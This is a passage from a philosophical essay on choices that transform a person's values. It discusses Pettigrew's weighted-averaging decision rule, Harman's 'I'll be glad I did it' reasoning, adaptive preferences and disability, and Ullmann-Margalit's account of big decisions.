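Moral improvement is a harder problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledge that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They call fixed moral values clearly undesirable, although they think most random changes would be worse. In *Risking Belief*, Schwenkler (2020) considers a reader who expects a philosophy chapter to reach false conclusions. Given her present beliefs, she has some reason to stop reading so that its arguments don't mislead her. Schwenkler expects philosophers to find that closed-minded.

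The principle protects bad values as well as good ones. A murderer could refuse a pill that would take away his wish to kill, by the same reasoning as Gandhi's. Yudkowsky and colleagues accept that the same is true of machines, which is why they want designers to build an AI that prefers to be benevolent instead of adding a conscience to restrain one that doesn't.

One reply is that many people already value being open to correction. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. He could change this by spending time with his friend Gail, and his present values give him a reason to do so. *Extrapolated volition*, a page on the website Arbital, argues that a pill that made you think it right to murder children would not make it right, but that people can still learn more about what is right. Someone who wants to do what is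 right, and not merely what she now believes to be right, can therefore refuse the pill and still listen to arguments.

This helps Gandhi and the reader of philosophy, but not the contented murderer, who has no wish for correction. Parenthood is also a hard case, because a new mother learns about her child while hormones and lack of sleep are also changing her. She can't easily tell in advance how much of the change will come from learning.

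Defenders of the Russian's wife can also say that a binding promise differs from a mere preference. Hare's boy only wanted to drive trains, whereas the Russian was an adult who foresaw the change, took legal steps against it, and persuaded his wife to make a promise. People can respect such a promise without letting every childhood wish bind an adult.

In Pettigrew's example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like to agree now, but he knows that as a pensioner he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he signs, he can't reverse the decision, but his signature is no evidence that he is a better judge now than he will be later of where the money should go. The Russian's case is similar. His wife's promise may give her a good reason to refuse him, but it gives him no reason in middle age to think that his younger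 self was right about the land.

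## Thought experiments that side with the later values

People often settle a choice by asking how they will feel about it afterwards, which amounts to letting the later standpoint decide. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an everyday example. She could work on a paper this evening or go to a film. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she concludes that she should work. The inference is:

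1. If I do this, I'll be glad I did it.
2. So I should do it.

Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened, all things considered, to what would have happened otherwise. Someone can be glad in this sense without feeling cheerful.

In this example the inference works because the paper really matters more than the film. That makes it right for her to work and also makes her glad afterwards, so her gladness is good evidence that she chose well. The later person has often seen more, too. A parent, for example, remembers being childless. But nobody knows both of two life paths from the inside, as Harman (2015) points out in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. A fifty-year-old mother remembers being childless at thirty, but she has never been childless at fifty, which is part of what she gave up.

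### Treating a later self as an expert

If the later person knows more, perhaps the earlier one should defer to her as people defer to experts. Pettigrew examines this idea, starting with beliefs. Under the Reflection Principle, proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, your confidence in something now should be the average of the levels of confidence you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each. Suppose you know that tomorrow you will be either 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, with equal probability. Then you should be 65% confident today.

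The rule fails for someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space. One could restrict the rule to rational later beliefs that are reached rationally, but Pettigrew thinks this is still too broad. Suppose the evidence about a stock market crash justifies any confidence between 44% and 47%, and over two hours your confidence drifts from 45% to 46% without your learning anything. Both levels of confidence are reasonable, and the later one isn't based on any more information.

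Pettigrew concludes that the right response depends on how well the other belief indicates the truth. He borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people judge a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, and nobody can predict which one will be wrong. You judge that a hypothesis is true, so you are 90% confident in it. Then you ask one of the others, who disagrees. One of you must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so your confidence should fall to 50%. If the other person had agreed, you would both have to be right, so you could be certain. The same reasoning would apply if the other nine people were your future selves.

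To extend this to values, one has to treat values as beliefs about what is really valuable. Pettigrew illustrates that view with Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She thinks the true value of a soldier's life for her is either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and that a civilian life is worth 5 in either case. For her, soldiering is now worth

(0.5 × 9) + (0.5 × 1) = 5

so she is indifferent. By thirty she will be 90% confident in one of the two figures, and soldiering will then be worth one of these to her:

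(0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 1) = 8.2

(0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.8

She thinks the two later values are equally likely, and they average 5, which is her value today. So until she knows which one she will end up with, she has no later value to defer to. If she found out now that she would reach 8.2 by learning more about what is valuable, she should adopt that figure and enlist.

Franklin, another of Pettigrew's characters, now prefers health charities to educational ones. He has seen enough relatives' preferences change with age to expect his own to reverse by retirement. He thinks both rankings are reasonable. Since he has no sign that his relatives discovered anything, he has no obligation to adopt their ranking early.

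Pettigrew rejects the view behind Effie's calculation. The calculation requires a fact about exactly how much better studying physics is than playing in a band. Most people accept that some things are objectively better than others, but it is hard to believe there is a fact that precise. A later self can certainly be an expert on how tiring a baby is or how one's friends will react. But there don't seem to be experts on how much family should matter relative to friends, so a prospective parent has nobody to defer to on that question.

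### Deborah's two possible children

In an example of Pettigrew's, Deborah has decided to have a baby but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone. She would much rather wait. But a child conceived three months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and will not wish she had had another. Deborah can therefore truthfully say that if she conceives now, she'll be glad she did, but she should obviously still wait.

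Harman denies that love would cloud her judgment, and discusses a similar case of a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has the baby, she may later see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. Her love for the child makes this preference reasonable, and before conception there is nobody for her to love. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable later and unreasonable now even if the person's judgment and information stay the same. Preferences differ from beliefs in this way because the people we love change over time and the truth about Saturday's weather does not.

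Deborah would also be glad if she waited, so the inference recommends both options. Harman also rejects the idea that either choice would therefore be fine, since the fourteen-year-old would be glad either way and it would still be unreasonable for her to conceive now. Nor should a person pick whichever option would make her *more* glad. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely make ends meet, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off with a fifth child. If she had the child, she could not bear the thought of its not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad, as people are when they have been prudent.

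According to Pettigrew, the inference makes the wrong comparison. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. In invented numbers:

| Menu | Value of the dessert you get | Value of the other dessert |
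|---|---|---|
| Love both, get sorbet | 8 | 10 |
| Hate both, get ice cream | −8 | −10 |

On the first menu you will wish you had the other dessert, and on the second you will be glad you don't. The first menu is still better, because 8 is more than −8. What matters is how much you would like each dessert with the tastes you would have while eating it. (This assumes that both sets of tastes share a scale, which is easier to believe about desserts than about lives.)

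Pettigrew says "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always deeply mistaken. Harman treats future gladness as a reason to think a choice is right, though other facts can defeat it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Gladness can be evidence of a good choice without entering the calculation of which choice is best, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence of an illness without being part of it.

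Harman says the evidence is defeated if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. She applies this to joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Someone who likes her own laziness and her habit of challenging authority knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then approve of the change. Harman admits that "I'll be glad I did it" sounds like good reasoning here, but she rejects it. This case is closer than Deborah's to most transformative experiences, because only the recruit's character and values change and no new person comes into existence.

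Nearly all contented parents love their children, so a woman deciding whether to have a child learns little when parents say they wouldn't be without theirs. Harman suggests asking parents why they think their lives are better. If a parent answers only that otherwise this child would not exist, the woman should discount the answer. If the parent can describe what she gained, what she gave up and what the other life would probably have been like, the woman has some evidence. The same caution applies to surveys in which parents say they would do it again.

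### Being glad of what made us

People can also be glad of events that nobody should have brought about. Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, asks whether we can complain that God allowed the evils that shaped us. Without the First World War, Adams's own parents would probably never have met, and he would not exist. Other evils happen to people who already exist, but shape them so deeply that wishing the evil away is almost like wishing that somebody else had existed instead. His example is the American writer Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. Even if she would have been happier with both, that life would have contained very little of what she came to care about, so Adams thinks that as an adult she had no reason to wish for it for her own sake.

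Adams thinks that people's desire for the life they would otherwise have had usually weakens with time. Ten years after a disaster, you may still believe that the life you had planned would have been better, but no longer want to exchange your actual life for it. Before the disaster you had every reason to prefer the plan, and you need not have been mistaken at either time. But Adams adds that when we judge the person who acted, what was preferable before the act generally matters most.

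R. Jay Wallace goes further in his 2013 book on regret, which he summarises in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016). By regret he means a preference, all things considered, that the past had been different. Affirmation is the opposite preference. Wallace argues that if you affirm something you love, you are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist. On this view, a young mother who loves her child can't regret the decision to conceive, even if it was a bad one. Bernard Williams had described a painter, based loosely on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art and later can't regret it. Wallace denies that the painter's inability to regret his decision justifies it after the fact.

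Wallace thinks the commitment requires people who love expensive pursuits to affirm the unjust social conditions that made those pursuits possible. For all anyone knows, people may even have to affirm atrocities without which their loved ones would never have been born. He calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

It isn't clear that love commits anyone to so much. A man who owes his existence to the First World War might love his life and still think it would have been better, all things considered, if millions of people had not died. Adams recommends ambivalence, in which we are grateful for the people we love but still feel sorrow and outrage at what happened. Neither view gives the later standpoint authority over the choice. If Wallace is right, people can be committed to affirming decisions that were wrong, and if he is wrong, a parent can be glad of a child without approving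 of the decision to have it.

### Sour grapes and disabled people's testimony

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, used the fox as his model of an *adaptive preference*, which a person forms by adjusting to limited options. Such a person's contentment may be weak evidence that their life is good. Parents are somewhat like the fox, because they can't go back to being childless and the loss is easier to bear if they believe that childless life was rather empty.

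Observers often explain disabled people's contentment in the same way. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, criticises those who treat a deaf person's preference for her own life as sour grapes. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes on the assumption behind such dismissals, that being disabled is worse than not being disabled. Most people today regard this as common sense, but in the 1950s most people thought the same about being gay, and Europeans in the 1200s probably thought it about being female.

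The charge of adaptation can make an assumption impossible to test. Suppose someone is sure that deafness makes a life worse. If a deaf woman complains, he believes her, and if she says she is content, he concludes that she has adapted. Nothing she could say would count against his view. Barnes's comparison shows that common sense can't serve as the independent evidence that the charge needs, though it doesn't show that common sense is wrong about every disability.

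Harman believes it is worse to be deaf than to hear, but she doesn't accuse deaf adults of sour grapes. She thinks a deaf woman can reasonably be glad of the life she has had, whether or not a hearing life would have been better for her. Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks Harman has not shown that what deaf people lose outweighs what they gain. Hearing people deserve the same scrutiny as deaf people, because they too have grown attached to the lives they have had, and most of them find it hard to identify with the deaf person they might have been.

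Another complication is that people describe their lives with the ideas available to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Barnes's point that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration" but hardly offers them the idea of thriving in an unconventional body. So a disabled person's testimony might overstate how good her life is, but it might also understate it.

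Some of the argument is about what society owes people. The political philosopher Jessica Begon points out that a person's preference can be a poor guide to what they are entitled to without being irrational. For example, a wheelchair user may be happy to stay at home and not mind that the town library has no ramp. Even if he is right that his life is good, the town may still owe him a ramp.

### Telling adjustment from discovery

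Suppose someone is content after a change. How much we learn from this depends on how likely she was to be content in any case. Say that 90% of people would be content if the change had been good for them, and 30% if it had been bad. Her contentment then makes it

0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

times as likely as before, in terms of odds, that the change was good for her. If 90% would be content either way, the ratio is 1 and we learn nothing. Deborah's gladness is like this, because she would love either child.

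Nobody can look these percentages up, since people disagree about which lives are good. One check that doesn't require agreement is to make the missing option available. If somebody gives the fox a ladder and he eats the grapes happily, he was probably only consoling himself. If he tastes them and walks away, he may really not like grapes. This check is rarely possible for the changes that matter most. Parents can't try being childless again, and a cochlear implant at forty is not the same option as one in infancy.

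Another check is to consider the other possible futures. Howard retells the journalist A. J. Liebling's story about an old French circus clown whose father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it. If the father had told him "you'll be glad I did it", he would have been right. Howard thinks this reasoning is mistaken because it considers only one future. A son with sound legs would hardly have wished that his father had broken them. The comparison is less clear for a deaf baby, who might well grow up to be glad of the decision with or without an implant. Howard regards that choice as hard, which seems fair.

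One can also ask what exactly the person likes better. A father who says that he laughs more, sleeps less and has lost touch with two friends gives a childless man information he can assess by his own values. If the father says that nothing matters to him now except his daughter, he is mainly reporting a change in what he values. Both statements may be sincere, but only the first lets the childless man check whether he has misjudged family life.

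None of these checks can establish that a new goal is the correct one. For example, a parent can learn a lot about parenthood without learning that family should come first.

### A choice that she will regret either way

In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years and is deciding whether to write it. She knows that writing it would raise her literary standards. The finished book would meet her current standards but not the higher ones, so if she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her current standards and know that the book would have met them, so she will wish she had written it.

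Suppose Cheragh decides to do whatever her later self would prefer. If she intends to write the book, her later self will prefer that she hadn't, so she should drop it. But once she drops it, her later self will wish she had written it, so she should take it up again. Each time she changes her plan to suit her later self, she also changes what her later self will prefer. Deborah, by contrast, will approve of whatever she does. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call choices like Deborah's *self-reinforcing* and choices like Cheragh's *self-frustrating*.

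Pettigrew doesn't think Cheragh's choice poses a special problem for his own rule, which averages a person's values at different times. Under this rule, she weighs how much she would value writing the book if she wrote it and how much she would value not writing it if she didn't, but not what she would then think of the option she had rejected. This gives her an answer, but only because she no longer decides by her later values alone.

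Cheragh could also ask whether her standards would rise because she had learned something. If writing the book would teach her to see real faults in it, she already has reason to think less of it, and any later regret at not writing it would be based on a mistake. If her new standards would merely be different, she has no such reason to trust them. Even if she would learn something, she might still write the book, because writing it could be the only way for her to become a better judge.

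## Decision rules that give weight to both

Gandhi relies only on his current values when he refuses the pill, while someone who reasons "I'll be glad I did it" relies only on the values she will have later. Pettigrew thinks a person should use both, by averaging how much an option is worth to them at different times. Some times can have more *weight* than others, meaning a larger share of influence on the decision.

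### Aneri's two job offers

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. She likes having some say over her work. The council job would give her a little and the police job almost none, so with her current values she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects police training to make her more of a conformist. Pettigrew supposes that police work is worth 3 to her now and would be worth 10 once she had adapted, while conservation work is worth 5 to her now and would stay the same because that job wouldn't change her values.

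Let *a* be the weight of her present values and 1 − *a* the weight of her later ones. The two jobs then score:

Police: (a × 3) + ((1 − a) × 10) = 10 − 7a

Conservation: (a × 5) + ((1 − a) × 5) = 5

She should join the police if 10 − 7*a* is more than 5, that is, if *a* is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights, police work scores 6.5 and she should join. If her present values get a weight of 0.8, it scores 4.4 and she should work for the council.

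If *a* is 1, Aneri reasons like Gandhi and decides not to join the police, because 3 is less than 5. If *a* is 0, she defers entirely to the officer she would become and joins. So she still has to decide how much authority each standpoint has when she chooses *a*.

When the outcome is uncertain, the full rule is to pick the act A with the highest value of

EU(A) = Σ p_now(S) × [Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(A, S)]

Here p_now(S) is the probability she now gives to the world turning out as S if she does A, uᵢ is her utility function at time i in that world, and wᵢ is the weight of that time. The weights add up to 1. She scores each job only by values she would hold at some point in a life with that job. As an officer, she would give conservation work just 1, but she leaves that number out because she would never come to think that way if she took the conservation job.

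The rule averages utilities but uses only present beliefs. Pettigrew compares Aneri to someone deciding for a group. All the members want the decision to rest on accurate beliefs, so none can complain if she uses her own, as long as she has taken account of what the others know. They could complain if she considered only her own values. Someone who sides with the earlier standpoint can reply that Aneri isn't acting for a group, just as Gandhi doesn't owe the killer he might become a say in whether to take the pill.

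### Why an average

To defend averaging, Pettigrew imagines three friends who value an evening out differently:

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |

A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be poor, because 6 and 4 would be closer to the values of each of the three people. Pettigrew's principle is that a compromise should be no further from people's values than necessary.

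If you plot each friend as a point on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle they form. For any compromise outside the triangle, some average inside it is closer to all three friends. Moving from one average to any other point takes you further from at least one friend. The same holds if the three points represent one person at three times, so only weighted averages satisfy the principle.

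This proof measures the distance between two sets of values in a straight line. Suppose we add up the differences instead. Aneri now gives 3 to police work and 5 to conservation, and as an officer she would give them 10 and 1. A compromise of 10 and 5 is then 7 away from her present values and 4 away from her later ones, and no average is closer to both. Pettigrew rules out this measure with a condition on how much distance is added when two people rank the same pair of options in opposite orders. The condition is reasonable but not obvious, so the case for averaging is weaker than the word "proof" suggests. The proof also doesn't favour any particular weights, since giving all the weight to present values, or all of it to future ones, satisfies the principle too.

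### Measuring two selves on one scale

You can't find the average temperature of the Earth by combining Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other, and you can't average Aneri's present and later utilities unless they are on the same scale. If we halved all her later utilities, they would describe her later preferences equally well, because she would still rank everything in the same order and take the same gambles. However, police work would then be worth 5 to her as an officer, and its score would be 3a + 5(1 − a). That is below 5 whenever her present values have any weight, so she should turn the police down.

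Utilities lack a common scale because of how decision theorists measure them. They assign arbitrary numbers to a person's worst and best outcomes, say 0 and 10, and use gambles to place everything else in between. If she is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 7.5. 0 and 100 would work just as well as endpoints. The method compares a person's desires at one time with each other, but doesn't measure how strong they are compared with her desires at another time. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with raising this problem in 2015 for the selves of a single person.

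The simplest repair is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for life to go. When Michael thinks of a new form of torture, it becomes his worst outcome and is set at 0, which raises the value of every outcome between it and his best, such as eating lemon ice cream.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested asking someone to imagine herself in two people's places. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be herself now in one situation or her future self in another. But Paul argues that people can't imagine their transformed selves well enough to do this. Jacob Ross, writing about uncertainty between moral theories, looked for outcomes that all the theories value equally. Eating chocolate ice cream isn't such an outcome for Aneri. Police training won't change how much she likes it, but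 she would be eating it as either a police officer or a conservation officer, and the training would change how much she values each of those lives.

Pettigrew's own solution, *matching intervals*, compares the change in a person's utility for one outcome with the gap between her utilities for two outcomes at a single time. Suppose Aneri once assigned a utility of 3 to police work and 10 to running her own nature reserve. As an officer, she might judge that the rise in how much she values police work equals the old gap between it and the reserve. That gap was 7, so police work is now worth 3 + 7 = 10 on her old scale. A second comparison of this kind, for a different outcome, puts all her later utilities on that scale.

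To make these comparisons, Aneri has to remember how strongly she used to want things. The studies Bailey cites suggest that people whose views have shifted are bad at this. Aneri also needs the figures before she joins, so she would have to work from what serving officers say about their own changes. The 10 in her calculation is therefore at best a rough estimate.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that the gambles used to measure utilities fail when an experience's risks are part of its value. Without the danger, mountaineering would be a different experience and worth less to mountaineers. Similarly, a teacher may be proud of having stayed committed to her students partly because she could have become as jaded as her colleagues. The standard method assumes that a chance of something matters only for what one might get. For Pettigrew, the gambles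 are like a thermometer that usually works but sometimes gives a false reading, so he can accept that they fail in some cases. But he would need another way to measure utilities in those cases, and Randell thinks many transformative choices carry risks of this kind.

### Bykvist's marriage case

Pettigrew says that an earlier paper by the philosopher Krister Bykvist comes closest to what he is trying to do. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who, like Cheragh, will prefer the other option whichever she picks: being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. He concludes that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she ought to do for her own good. With invented numbers:

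| If she | Value of married life | Value of single life |
|---|---|---|
| Marries | 8 | 10 |
| Stays single | −8 | −10 |

On Bykvist's view, the envy she would feel toward single people once married is no reason against marrying. She should compare only the 8 with the −10, so she should marry.

The same numbers show why it is risky to define what is good for a person by her preferences alone. If a life is good for her when she wants it while living it, married life is good for her and single life is bad. But if the better life is the one she prefers, single life is better for her once she is married, because she then prefers it. A bad life would then be better for her than a good one. Bykvist warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that anyone who accepts both definitions risks incoherence.

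Pettigrew's rule leaves out such envy too. But Bykvist asks what would be best for her, whereas Pettigrew asks which values should guide her choice. He allows those values to include loyalty to her present values and debts to her past selves. The difference could change Aneri's choice. If only her feelings while doing each job count, she compares 10 with 5 and joins the police. Under Pettigrew's rule she can refuse, because the 3 that police work is worth to her today also counts.

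### The adoption example

Pettigrew points out that his rule can give different answers to the same question, depending on how much detail goes into the description. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. Being her father is worth 2 to him now in either case, and not adopting is worth 1. As he got to know her, his beliefs about her temperament would change and his values would swing with them. After five years, for instance, he might be 75% sure that she was an extrovert. He would then give 6 to being the father of an extrovert and −10 to being the father of an introvert, so being Sophie's father would be worth

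(0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × −10) = 4.5 − 2.5 = 2

Pettigrew chose the numbers so that fatherhood, described without mentioning the child's temperament, is worth 2 to him now, in five years and in ten. Every average of these values is 2, which is more than 1, so he should adopt.

In the detailed description, he scores each way that Sophie's temperament and his own beliefs could turn out. In one of them she is an introvert, but he thinks she is probably an extrovert after five years and changes his mind by the tenth. With equal weights for the three times, that comes to

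(2 − 10 + 6) ÷ 3 = −2/3

There are eight such possibilities. Pettigrew multiplies each score by a probability, adds the products and gets 0. Since 0 is less than 1, he should not adopt.

The 0 comes from an inconsistency in the example. The probabilities include a one-in-three chance that he ends up certain of the wrong temperament, but the beliefs he describes rule that out. With probabilities that fit those beliefs, the detailed description also gives 2.

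But other cases do show the problem. Suppose that as a father he would come to love whichever temperament Sophie had, without ever noticing which it was. He would give 6 to her actual temperament and −2 to the other, and would still think each equally likely. If the description leaves out her temperament, fatherhood will be worth (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × −2) = 2 to him. If it includes her temperament, fatherhood will be worth 6, whichever temperament she has. Averaging each figure equally with his present 2 gives 2 without the detail and 4 with it. If not adopting were worth 3, adding the detail would change the advice from not adopting to adopting.

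Pettigrew's solution is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any of the decision-maker's past, present or future selves ever cares about. Further detail changes none of their utilities, so the advice stays the same. This works in principle, but a prospective parent can't list concerns that have never occurred to her. Surveys don't solve this problem, since a parent who rates parenthood as a whole gives the same kind of undetailed value that caused the original trouble.

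### What should set the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts hardly any limits on the weights, but he offers three considerations a person might use to set them. The first is a debt to the past. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours in hard manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later gave up her own hobbies to teach Roshni. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has since died, wanted her to go to university. Few people would criticise Roshni for letting this tip a close decision. Pettigrew goes further and argues that anyone who justly benefits from another's sacrifice *owes* some weight to that person's wishes.

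He then applies this to Blandine, who has lost her wish to play in a band and now wants to study physics. She stayed at home to practise and study while her friends went out, and the studying helped her get into university. So he thinks she owes some weight to her younger selves' musical ambitions. One objection is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, but Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that none of Blandine's younger selves gave it up either, since each still had its values when it stopped existing. That reply will persuade only people who already think of a person as a series of selves.

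He also says that an act isn't a sacrifice if the person expected something in return. This excludes a lot of ordinary ambition. If Blandine practised because she was looking forward to life as a musician, she was working for a benefit she didn't get, and her present self may owe nothing for the practice.

Pettigrew also gives more weight to selves with closer psychological connections to the present one. People usually share more memories, beliefs and traits with themselves next year than with themselves in forty years, and Pettigrew agrees with Parfit that this makes it reasonable to care less about the distant future.

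His remaining consideration is shared values, and he supports it by showing what goes wrong with equal weights. Imagine a woman in an oppressive society who can either campaign for a small improvement or teach herself to like things as they are. Say that the society is worth 2 to her as it is and would be worth 4 after the campaign, but that if she adapted she would come to value it at 10. Pettigrew counts one past, one present and one future self:

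Campaign: (4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4

Adapt: (2 + 2 + 10) ÷ 3 = 4.67

Equal weights favour adapting, a result he rightly finds intolerable. If her adapted self gets a weight of only 0.1 because its values are so far from her present ones, adapting scores (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 10) = 2.8, and she should campaign.

This brings back the authority of the earlier standpoint, because the more an experience transforms a person, the less her later values will count. It can also have a strange result for Aneri. Suppose her later self would get a weight of 0.4 if police work came to be worth 10 to her, but only 0.1 if it came to be worth 20:

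(0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 10) = 5.8

(0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 20) = 4.7

If the weight falls quickly enough, she should join in the first case but not in the second, where the job would suit her better. Pettigrew welcomes this effect in the case of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows he will later want the money for other things. The older Fernando shouldn't be able to outvote the younger one simply by wanting the money more. That seems fair in Fernando's case, but it is harder to see why Aneri should turn down a job because she would come to value it so highly.

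### Paying twice to change one's mind

If a person always gives the most weight to her present self, her preferences will change as that self changes. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. He pays a little in the morning to get the *Hamilton* ticket, then pays again in the afternoon to swap it for the *In the Heights* ticket, which he could have had for free that morning.

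The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this kind of exploitation in 2018 to argue against Parfit. Psychological connection weakens quickly at first, as short-term memories fade, and slowly after that. Someone who cares about her future selves in proportion to this connection will therefore mind an hour's delay today much more than the same delay a year from now. Once the year has passed, she will mind that delay more and may reverse her plans, and anyone who can predict this can make money from her.

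Pettigrew accepts that his rule exposes people to exploitation. A few days into her training, Aneri might pay to secure a future post with some independence, and years later she might pay to get out of it. But he denies that this makes her irrational. She has no particular reason to expect those two offers, and with different preferences she would do worse in other situations. People with inconsistent probabilities can be exploited too, but in their case mathematicians can prove that some consistent set would serve them better on average. No such proof is available for changing preferences, because it would need a fixed set of values for judging the results.

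This reply seems right. The objection doesn't favour the earlier standpoint either, because someone who always follows her present values can be exploited in the same way when those values change. Weights that stayed the same throughout life would prevent this exploitation, and Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights would be equal. But then Aneri would have to give the values she will have in fifty years as much weight as her present ones, and she might hardly recognise the resulting decisions as her own.

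### Who decides the weights

In a 2021 summary of the book, Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of selves in which the present self makes the decisions until the next one takes over, and has something like a moral duty to the others. One worry is that this turns a person's future selves into strangers. A woman who saves for her old age doesn't normally think of herself as supporting an old lady she has never met. Pettigrew can answer that the members of a collective may be as close as a family, and that the weights can reflect this. But most people would let a woman accept a hard year for her own later benefit much more readily than they would let her impose one on her sister. That difference is harder to explain if her selves are separate enough to need fair treatment.

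In a review of Pettigrew's book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that it moves too quickly past higher-order utilities, which measure how much someone values having one set of values over another. Pettigrew rejects a theory that would let these utilities overrule everything else, but they could still affect how much weight each set of values gets. Aneri might dread becoming a conformist, or she might admire conformists and wish she were more like them. Her later values could be equally far from her present ones in both cases, but it would be odd if they had to get the same weight.

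Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule gives little practical guidance because it leaves so much freedom in choosing the weights. In the published book, Fernando wants to give his money to charity, but when he is older he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money to charity now, since his present values are the closest to him. Burri reverses the case with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better, but notes that the rule equally allows giving them less.

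The disagreement about parenthood remains under this rule. Someone who thinks that parents discover what matters will give a prospective mother's later values a lot of weight, while someone who thinks that parents merely adapt will give those values little. Both can use the rule without changing their minds. Designers of AI assistants face a similar choice when users' preferences change. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

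The rule can still narrow a disagreement. If Aneri's figures are roughly right, friends who would give her present values a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6 should all tell her to join the police. They need to resolve their disagreement about the weight only if one of them would set it above 5/7.

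## Reasons for a change that is still under way

The averaging rule compares the values Aneri has now with the values she would have as an officer, as if the change would happen overnight. But police training takes months, and halfway through she would be partly a conformist and still making decisions. If most changes are like this, a person might find reasons along the way that she could not have had at the start. She might then never have to decide all at once which standpoint should take priority.

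### Opting, converting and drifting

*Big Decisions* opens by comparing decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* explains the idea with a trip to the shops. Planning the week's groceries is a middle-sized decision, well suited to weighing costs against benefits. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf is a small one. There is nothing to weigh, so Ullmann-Margalit says the shopper merely *picks* a box.

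Big decisions change the beliefs and desires that a person decides with, and Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways of going through such a change. Someone who *opts* knows that the decision will transform her and that she can't go back, and she stays aware of the life she turned down. Someone who *converts* is swept into a new outlook, often without feeling that she weighed it against the old one. People can be converted by love, ambition or communism as well as by religion. Someone who *drifts* makes ordinary decisions and only later sees that they added up to a big one. A couple might move twice for work, keep putting off a talk about children, and realise at forty-five that they have decided against having any.

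Ullmann-Margalit thought that nobody could opt rationally, but she hoped that people could opt *reasonably*. One of her notes quotes a poem by Piet Hein, who advises tossing a coin because, while it is in the air, you suddenly know what you are hoping for. That tells a person what she wants now, but she also needs to consider what she will want after the change.

Her more useful suggestion is to break the decision up. In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) describes how small steps can replace one transformative choice with a series of ordinary ones that change the person over time. It helps if the person can reverse the steps. Someone drawn to a religious order can stay for a weekend, then for a summer, and go home after either. Drifters also move by small steps, but without considering where the steps are leading.

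The strategy suits some changes better than others. A woman who is unsure about having children can look after her niece for two weeks, but she can't become a parent on a trial basis. However carefully she approaches parenthood, the last step is almost as big as the original decision.

### A student learning to love music

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes a gradual change that the person works at, which she calls *aspiration*. Her main example is a student who takes a class because she wants to appreciate classical music more than she does.

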